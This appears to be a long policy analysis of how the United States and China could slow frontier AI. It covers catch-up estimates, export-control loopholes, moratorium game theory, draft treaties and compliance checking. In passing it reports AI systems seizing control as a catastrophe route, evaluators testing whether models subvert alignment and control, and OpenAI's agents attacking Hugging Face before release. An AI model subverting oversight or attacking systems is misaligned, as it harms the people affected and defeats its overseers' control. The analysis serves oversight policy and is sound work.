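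This poses a difficulty for the AI Futures Project, which favors the risk limit and the age limit because they save time for the end. But the project also suggests relaxing the risk limit if China accelerates, while the limit in Gan's calculation stays fixed however close the follower gets. The follower in the model also never slows down in response to the leader. The results depend on the limits Gan chose, so they do not rule out a risk limit, but they show that a national law needs a way to loosen it when a foreign rival gets close.

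### How far ahead the United States is

The estimate of four to eight months dates from August 2026. In May, Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Both figures are judgements about how long Chinese developers take to match American models, and they could be too high or too low. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so the lead in unreleased models may differ from the lead in released ones. A distilled model may also do well on tests of the skills it copied, even though its developer could not have advanced that far alone.

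The estimate that China would need a year to catch up is less reliable than the estimate of the lead, because American companies have never stopped long enough to test it.

The gap between countries is different from the gap between closed and open-weight models, though people often confuse them. The first compares the best American model with the best Chinese one. The second compares the best model that companies keep on their own servers with the best one that anybody can download, regardless of where either was made. When Chinese developers published their best models, the two comparisons often gave similar results. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, so comparing American closed models with Chinese open ones would make the American lead look longer than it is. If an American company published its best model, the open-weight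 gap would disappear immediately, although Chinese research would be no further along.

The open-weight gap is easier to measure, since anyone can download a model and test it. It shows how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, including people who want to misuse it. To work out how long it can slow down while others continue, a government needs to use the gap between countries instead.

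A third comparison is of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In another study it cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Production is fairly easy to estimate, but these figures can miss chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter restrictions, so it has an interest in how people read the numbers.

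Even with the elevenfold advantage, a year may be too optimistic, and a government planning to halt its companies should not count on having that long. The follower in Gan's model does as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, but an elevenfold advantage would leave it with about 9 per cent. If it used that compute as effectively as the leader does, its own research would run at about 30 per cent of the leader's pace instead of 13, and it would catch up in roughly nine months.

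### How a national slowdown leaks

A slowdown in one country loses some of its effect if the work moves elsewhere, and AI training can move easily. The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. They can do this because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate has not passed it.

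American companies could use the same route if a law limited only training in the United States. A legislature can prevent this by binding the company instead of the data centre. Anthropic's sales policy is a commercial precedent for a rule based on ownership. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that it refuses to serve firms anywhere in the world if owners based in restricted regions such as China hold a majority. A law based on ownership would still not stop researchers from resigning and joining a laboratory abroad.

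Foreign developers can also win customers during a slowdown. Anthropic describes a possible 2028 in which Huawei and Alibaba data centres serve much of the developing world with models that are slightly worse than American ones but cheaper. Weak export controls are the cause in that scenario, but a long American slowdown could have a similar effect by giving cheap foreign models time to become good enough. Their developers could spend the extra revenue on chips and do more research of their own. They would then catch up sooner than Gan calculates, because Gan's model keeps compute growing at the same rate regardless of sales.

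This loss of customers would probably be small at first. A company that stops training can use the spare chips to serve more customers at lower prices, and a rule that reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers would push it to do so. Businesses also use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, according to Anthropic. The risk grows as foreign models approach the level where the American ones stopped. Nobody has measured either kind of leak for an AI slowdown.

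### Widening the lead first

Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake. He acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far companies in democratic countries can slow (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His September essay therefore also urged Washington to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, pursue smugglers and stop Chinese companies from remotely using restricted chips in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants better protection against the theft and unauthorized distillation of models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

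A longer lead would leave more time for safety. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. It also expects China to be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is far ahead. Amodei hopes pacing will give an extra year or two, but the AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing alone can give "at most a year or so". If that estimate is right, he needs a longer lead or China's cooperation.

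In Gan's model, slowing either diffusion or the follower's own research gives the leader time for a longer pause. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time only from 12 to 14.9 months, but if the leader uses the extra time to pause, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months and, with a similarly extended pause, lowers the probability to 24 per cent. Gan does not consider what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

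A lead of a year or more would be hard to reach through chip controls alone. With the figures from the monthly example, even a follower that did no research of its own would settle about 7.5 months behind, because at that distance copying alone would let it keep pace. Halving diffusion would eventually produce a 12-month lead. But the lead would take about ten months to grow from six months to nine, and American companies would have to keep going at full speed in the meantime. In an 18-month takeoff, that would use up more than half the time they could have spent being careful. These measures are therefore much more useful if they begin well before anyone needs to slow down.

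Anthropic's partial answer is that chip controls may also reduce copying, since distilling a model takes compute too. Enforcing the controls is the bigger problem. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

A wider lead also helps only if a government uses it to work on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington combined the export controls of October 2022 with efforts to help American companies reach artificial general intelligence first. Kumari reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he wants to keep the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how large a lead it needs, in which capabilities, and how China would react to an overwhelming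 one. If the United States always decides that it needs a larger lead, it will never slow down.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if the country is likely to win. They define racing as putting speed first, which means avoiding anything that slows one's own companies and trying to slow the competition. Export controls fit the second part of that definition, but Amodei proposes combining them with a slowdown at home, which would abandon the first part.

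They identify several ways powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems could seize control, a small group could use obedient AI to take over, or a country that feared losing could start a preventive war. Societies could also break down under a series of disruptions, or hand over power to AI little by little. Alignment research directly addresses only the danger of AI systems seizing control. Preventing the others also takes laws, treaties and public debate, which a race leaves little time for. A race could also threaten nuclear stability, for example if AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines.

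Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would let the winner dominate everyone else, even if no rival stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. If they are right, coming second is less terrible than supporters of racing fear, and a country has more freedom to slow down. But a winner that cannot dominate its rivals probably cannot make their AI safe either, so Gan's estimate for a one-sided pause would be closer to 94 per cent than to 29. These doubts therefore weaken the case for racing and for pausing alone, and strengthen the case for an agreement.

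Their argument that restraint makes a rival less likely to race is harder to judge. In 2025 they saw no race under way, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and many leading models were open-weight. Some of that evidence is now out of date. Chinese laboratories are publishing less of their best work, and Kumari reports Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese leaders who hear this may conclude that American restraint would not last. They may also see tighter chip controls as a sign that a slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

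If one country's restraint doesn't keep a rival from racing, threats might. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They think this could delay such projects, but not permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. If security improved so much that only missiles could stop a project, the threat could also lead to nuclear war.

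They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Gan's model covers that case, since its follower never slows down. A one-year pause by the leader still reduces the danger, by a lot if the danger ends everywhere once the leader finishes and by a little if it does not. Milder restraint is easier to defend, because *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. However, Gan counts only catastrophes, and a government that feared Chinese dominance as much as an accident would want to end the pause well before the year was up.

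## Deciding which countries an agreement needs and why they would join

The number of countries an agreement needs depends on how long the slowdown has to last. In Gan's example, the leading country can pause alone for about a year before its rival overtakes it. A longer pause needs the rival's consent, and a still longer one also needs the consent of any country that could catch up while the two wait.

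Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give rough figures for how long other developers would take to catch up in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped, half the time that the AI Futures Project allows. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these figures, the United States could pause for six months without a foreign partner, but a two-year pause would need China to join, and a ten-year pause would need nearly every country that could build or host a frontier developer.

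### Which countries could defeat an agreement

| What a country has | Examples | What it could do from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers and large amounts of compute | United States, China | Carry on the race itself |
| Factories and machines for advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Supply anyone else who stays out |
| Data centres that foreign companies can rent | Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil | Host training that members forbid at home |
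| Skilled researchers but less compute | Britain, France, Canada | Build a frontier developer, given several years |

Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines matter more to an agreement than the size of their AI companies suggests. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes the machines needed to print their finest patterns. If both sold only to members, most other countries would lack the chips to defeat the agreement, however good their researchers were. Beijing would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan would need a separate arrangement.

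Countries that rent out data centres are easy to overlook. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips there. A treaty between the United States and China would have to stop both American and Chinese companies from using chips in other countries in this way.

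A deal between the United States and China alone would cover most frontier development and need only two governments to agree. A coalition of democracies, the second step of Amodei's plan, would be easier to form and could control the supply of chips. But it would leave out China, the closest rival, so its members could slow down only until China caught up. A near-universal treaty could last longest, though it would take years to negotiate.

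Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to start the agreement and almost every other country to join. They expect the two governments to offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and to sanction those that refuse. This seems plausible for countries that rely on imported chips. The plan also depends on Washington and Beijing, which already disagree about chips, agreeing on which countries to sanction.

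### Many members or strict terms

When every member has to approve a treaty, the least willing member can weaken it. Suppose the United States and China would each cut their largest training runs to a tenth of their present size, while ten other countries would agree only to halve theirs. A uniform treaty among all twelve would cut the runs by half. The United States and China could agree to the deeper cut by themselves, but the work could continue in the other ten countries.

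Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, but its terms were weak. The countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not promise to slow its development.

Negotiators can avoid some of this trade-off by giving countries different duties. A country without a frontier developer loses little by promising to report its chips and refuse to host forbidden training, so it might accept strict rules on both. Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, govern their agreement and be able to revise its limits without waiting for every member. Other countries would then have to obey limits they could not change, so some might stay out.

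### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Neither superpower will join an agreement if it expects to do better by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, uses game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. One of its authors, Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

The game has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. With *W* at 1, a state gets 0 if its rival wins safely, so a *C* of 2 puts loss of control twice as far below defeat as a safe win is above it.

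A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none. If its rival pauses, racing also multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^*b*, where *b* is 0.15/σ and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. If σ is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 4.5, so a state that raced while an equal rival paused would win 82 per cent of the time.

Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Two conditions then decide what it does:

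- If its rival pauses, it pauses too when *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−*b*))*q* − 1.
- If its rival races, it still pauses when *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(*e*^*b* − 1)*q* − 1.

For two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the cutoffs are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between the cutoffs, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. The table applies the formulas to unequal states as well, using the paper's names for the four outcomes.

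| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: only the leader pauses | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A negotiator's task depends on how far apart the states are in AI development. Equal rivals need assurance that the other will keep to the agreement. When one state is far ahead, it may pause out of caution, but the state behind has the most to gain from cutting corners on safety because it would probably lose a fair contest. Reassuring that state would achieve little, so the leader would have to offer it something, such as a share of the benefits.

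A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier to reach. If *W* falls to 0.7, the cutoffs for equal states drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore help even if it changed nobody's view of the danger. Doubling σ, which measures how much luck determines the winner, also helps by lowering the cutoffs to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins.

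The result no longer holds if the two governments see the danger differently. If equal states put *C* at 10 and 1, the first pauses and the second races. The result also depends on how likely they think a loss of control is. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, equal states would need a *C* of at least 2.9 to pause together.

In this game, when both states pause, all the danger disappears, each keeps its original chance of winning, and neither loses anything by waiting. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits of AI and might end before researchers had made AI safe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their states choose only once, the race ends as soon as one of them succeeds, and each acts as a single player despite elections and rivalries at home. They expect a third competitor to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

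Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, pointing to expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded after 2023. This evidence is mixed. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable, but President Trump had already revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety that the paper cites as a sign of concern. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

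### The case that states will keep racing

Someone who expects the race to continue can accept the mathematics and still argue that *C* is too low to stop it. Governments have often seen rivals gain power from new technology, but they have never seen anyone lose control of a superintelligence. A government that thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as losing control of AI has a *C* of zero, so it would race in every row of the table.

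Better AI models also bring revenue, scientific results and military uses every year, long before anyone wins the race, and a country that pauses has to give up some of them. The game leaves out these interim benefits, although a 2026 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon includes them. If racing gave a state an extra benefit worth a tenth of victory, whatever happened later, the lower cutoff for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

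Another obstacle is the fear that the other side will not stop. In September 2025, the chief executive of Alibaba presented a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. When a public statement called for a ban the following month, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute cited the plan and argued that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). His argument is strongest against a ban by one country, and it applies to a joint ban only if China could cheat without the United States finding out in time.

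Finally, leaders would face the downsides of a moratorium now, while most of the benefit would come after they had left office. Even a country that would gain in the long run might therefore keep racing.

This case is more convincing as a description of 2026 than the argument for an imminent moratorium. It is weaker as a forecast for the next ten years, because *C* is a belief, and beliefs can change after an accident. The Hugging Face attack led employees and chief executives to support positions few of them had taken publicly before. A worse incident could lead governments to do the same, and they would then need an agreement they could sign quickly.

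### Four levels of agreement

Governments that will not accept a moratorium might still accept something smaller. Amodei sets out four levels of international agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. a ban on narrow dangerous uses
2. testing of models before release
3. a speed limit on AI that improves itself
4. a full pause

A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example, and even enemies benefit from each other's compliance. Testing delays products and may reveal what a model can do, but a company whose model passes can continue at full speed. Neither the ban nor testing is a slowdown in itself, unless a company has to stop development when its model fails a test.

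From the third level on, each country slows down while its rival might secretly keep going. Breaking the agreement also becomes more tempting, since a few months of unrestricted AI self-improvement could decide the race. The first two levels can therefore work with many members and light checks, while the third and fourth need strict checks on the few countries able to break the agreement. Success at the lower levels would give officials some practice working together, but would not prove that they could manage a speed limit.

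### Two complete designs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues belongs at the fourth level. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and known as Plan A, is a scenario that recommends what governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Most of the scenario is closer to the third level, but it later includes a pause. The table also uses *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

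| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Built around a joint US–China regulatory regime |
| Main limits | No training above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²², and a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence | No runaway self-improvement, with 98.5% of chips tracked and audited sites for AI work |
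| Stages | Gradual steps from current rules to the full agreement, then a halt | One to two years to build verification, rapid progress in the early 2030s, a pause in the mid-2030s, then wide deployment |
| End | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | Superintelligence around 2040 |

The limits in the draft treaty are very low. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a model with that much compute again. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better methods will keep producing more capable models from the same compute.

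The treaty also bans keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to reach the level that is banned outright.

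Plan A requires much less of governments at the start. Development pauses for alignment research only once models match human geniuses. Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Countries would receive most of the interim benefits that a moratorium postpones, which gives them more reason to join. But both sides would hold models not far below the dangerous level, so a government that broke the agreement would need little further progress to reach it. Under the draft treaty it would need much more, but it would also give up more benefits each year by staying in.

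They disagree mainly about whether regulators can control AI that does AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before such systems exist, because they fear progress would then become too fast to control. The AI Futures Project thinks a strong enough regime could let countries use them. Plan A also has a deadline, because it assumes that after about ten years someone could assemble enough compute without being noticed.

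Neither design explains how to get two suspicious governments to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. He reports that Plan A's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that in their own analysis they estimate the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 per cent. At a constant rate, that would be roughly 6 per cent a year. A prepared text still has some value at such odds, since governments may want one at short notice, but a country should not rely on either design for its safety.

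### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Governments have solved a similar membership problem once. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, so each could have let the others pay to protect it, but by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least 11 states had ratified it and those states accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Early members therefore did not have to limit their own industries while countries that made up most of the market stayed out. Once the protocol was in force, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also products that contained them.

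A simple example shows how the two rules worked together. Suppose a country saves 30 by staying out but would lose 100 if the whole world refused to trade with it. If its loss rises in proportion to members' share of the market, it gains by joining once that share exceeds 30 per cent. With members already at two thirds, it would lose 67 to save 30 by staying out. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions had in this way turned a free-riding problem into a coordination problem.

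Poorer countries also got a ten-year delay and, from 1990, a fund to pay their extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after wealthier members had agreed to the fund.

AI has one of the necessary features, a physical product that a few countries control. If members sold advanced chips and chipmaking machines only to one another, most countries would have to join to get them. China is the exception because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. It would have to offer access instead of threatening to remove it, and that offer may be losing value. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with an export licence, have plunged as China builds its own.

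An entry threshold would also need a different form. If the United States had the elevenfold advantage in compute over China that Anthropic describes, it could meet a two-thirds threshold almost by itself. The agreement would have to name both countries as required members, which would let either one block it.

Other features of the ozone problem are missing altogether:

- Companies had or could develop substitutes for CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling them. Nothing replaces a more capable AI model.
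- The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more than it cost the United States even if no other country acted. In the moratorium game, that corresponds to a *C* above the higher cutoff.
- No country expected to dominate the others by making the most CFCs.
- Customs officers can inspect a refrigerator. AI reaches customers over the internet, and most goods that companies design with its help carry no trace of it.

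The members of the Montreal Protocol considered a trade ban on goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Nearly everything made with AI likewise contains no AI, so a trade ban on AI would have to concentrate on chips.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 they agreed to talk again, but not about slowing AI down. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, they announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China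 says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

The dialogue has modest aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting that the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Shared testing practice could prepare for the second of Amodei's levels, but none of these aims reaches the third.

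Bessent had said that the sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is weak even for Amodei's first level. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

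At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that same day, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This position rules out a binding limit on the pace of AI development for now, regardless of what China offers.

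Xi has been more willing than Trump to discuss safeguards, and urged them at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But China's main initiatives would spread AI more widely rather than slow it. In July, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. Xi later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These partnerships could help China bring other countries into a treaty, but they could also give those countries the means to stay out of it. Because Trump has ruled out limits, Xi has not had to show whether he would accept them.

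The dispute over chips makes a deal harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November export rule, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Offering them sooner in return for a limit on the pace of AI development would give China the kind of inducement a country that is behind needs to join, but it would also shorten the American lead if China broke its word. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

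## Checking compliance, answering breaches and ending an agreement

If the United States and China ever accept limits, each will want to know early enough to respond if the other breaks them. Companies that slow down together face the same problem on a smaller scale. The checks become harder as the scope widens. Outsiders can judge one company's promise by working inside it. To enforce a limit on a national industry, auditors have to check how several companies use their chips. Rival states also have to worry about chips the other side never declared.

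### Evaluators inside a company

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised the same. Anthropic began giving this access on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

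Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information than SecureBio and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers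 use to align and control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

These evaluators have less freedom than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to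 deepen the arrangement.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking the company to confirm what they said.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Banks can't pick their examiners, and no law obliges Anthropic to invite METR. An evaluator can still criticize the company that chose it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff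 survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

None of these evaluators checks a limit on speed, because neither company has accepted one. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, but an auditor would need those details to check its pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breach only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model of two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm sees the other's capabilities only when the other deploys them, after a lag of *L*. If both have agreed to advance at the speed of safety research, *g*, a firm that secretly advances at the top speed of 1 gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the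 gap while the first firm keeps racing.

The table applies their formulas to the illustrative profits from the earlier two-firm example, with safety again advancing at half the top speed. It also assumes a discount rate of 20 per cent a year and a constant hazard once capabilities pass what safety research can handle.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the slower pace |
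|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, because both prefer to race |
| 5.2% | 3 months |
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| Above 10% | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the firms only weakly prefer to slow down together. If detection took eight months, a firm that cheated would build a lead worth four months of full-speed progress. When the danger is great enough, each firm holds back out of fear for itself and does not need to watch the other.

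In this version of the model, a hidden capability earns no money and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release, so the model understates the danger of undeployed capabilities. It may also overstate the temptation to cheat, since a firm that secretly rushed ahead would endanger itself before it made any profit.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside each firm, could shorten the delay. Current programmes do this only in part. A public report on alignment may appear months after the work it describes, and may leave out how capable the newest model is. A short monthly statement that a company had stayed within the limit would be more useful for keeping rivals to a common pace.

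### Auditing how an industry uses its chips

A limit on several companies needs a common measure, and compute is the easiest to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and auditors verify as much of the register as they can. The operator must then show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

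The lower the limit on training, the more of a data centre's computing auditors must verify. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At half their peak speed, the chips would need about 56 million of those hours to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. That is nearly two thirds of the year's total, which a company could hardly hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, needs only about 560,000 chip-hours. Auditors who verified 99 per cent of the chip-hours would still leave 876,000 unexplained, enough for a forbidden run.

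Auditors can test the register by re-running a random sample of its jobs. Suppose one entry in a hundred is false and re-running the job always exposes it. A sample of 100 jobs then has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. But the company has to let someone run its code, so it needs to trust the place where the code is run.

The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because companies fear legal action. A manager who falsifies a register also needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and say both have strong precedents. Interviews are less useful when evaluators can talk only to approved staff.

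### Inspecting a rival state

When rival states make an agreement, no court can punish either one for lying, and each can use its intelligence services to hide a breach. Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance under these conditions. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips, then set aside facilities too small to matter, and finally check that the rest were not running forbidden training.

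Inspectors would track chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret buildings. A developer can spread one training run across many data centres that may all look ordinary, but the advanced chips it uses have to come from a small, well-known supply chain.

| Method | What it can detect | What the other side learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips leaving a data centre | What inspectors see on site | Permission to enter; the method itself could start immediately |
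| Chips report their own location | Chips that have moved | Possibly only the general area | Chips secure enough to stop a state from faking the signal |
| Registers of chip use, with some jobs re-run | False entries and unexplained chip-hours | Code and data, unless the facility is secure | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Measurements such as power use | Training disguised as other work | Little, unless inspectors also see some code | A method that a determined state could not fool |
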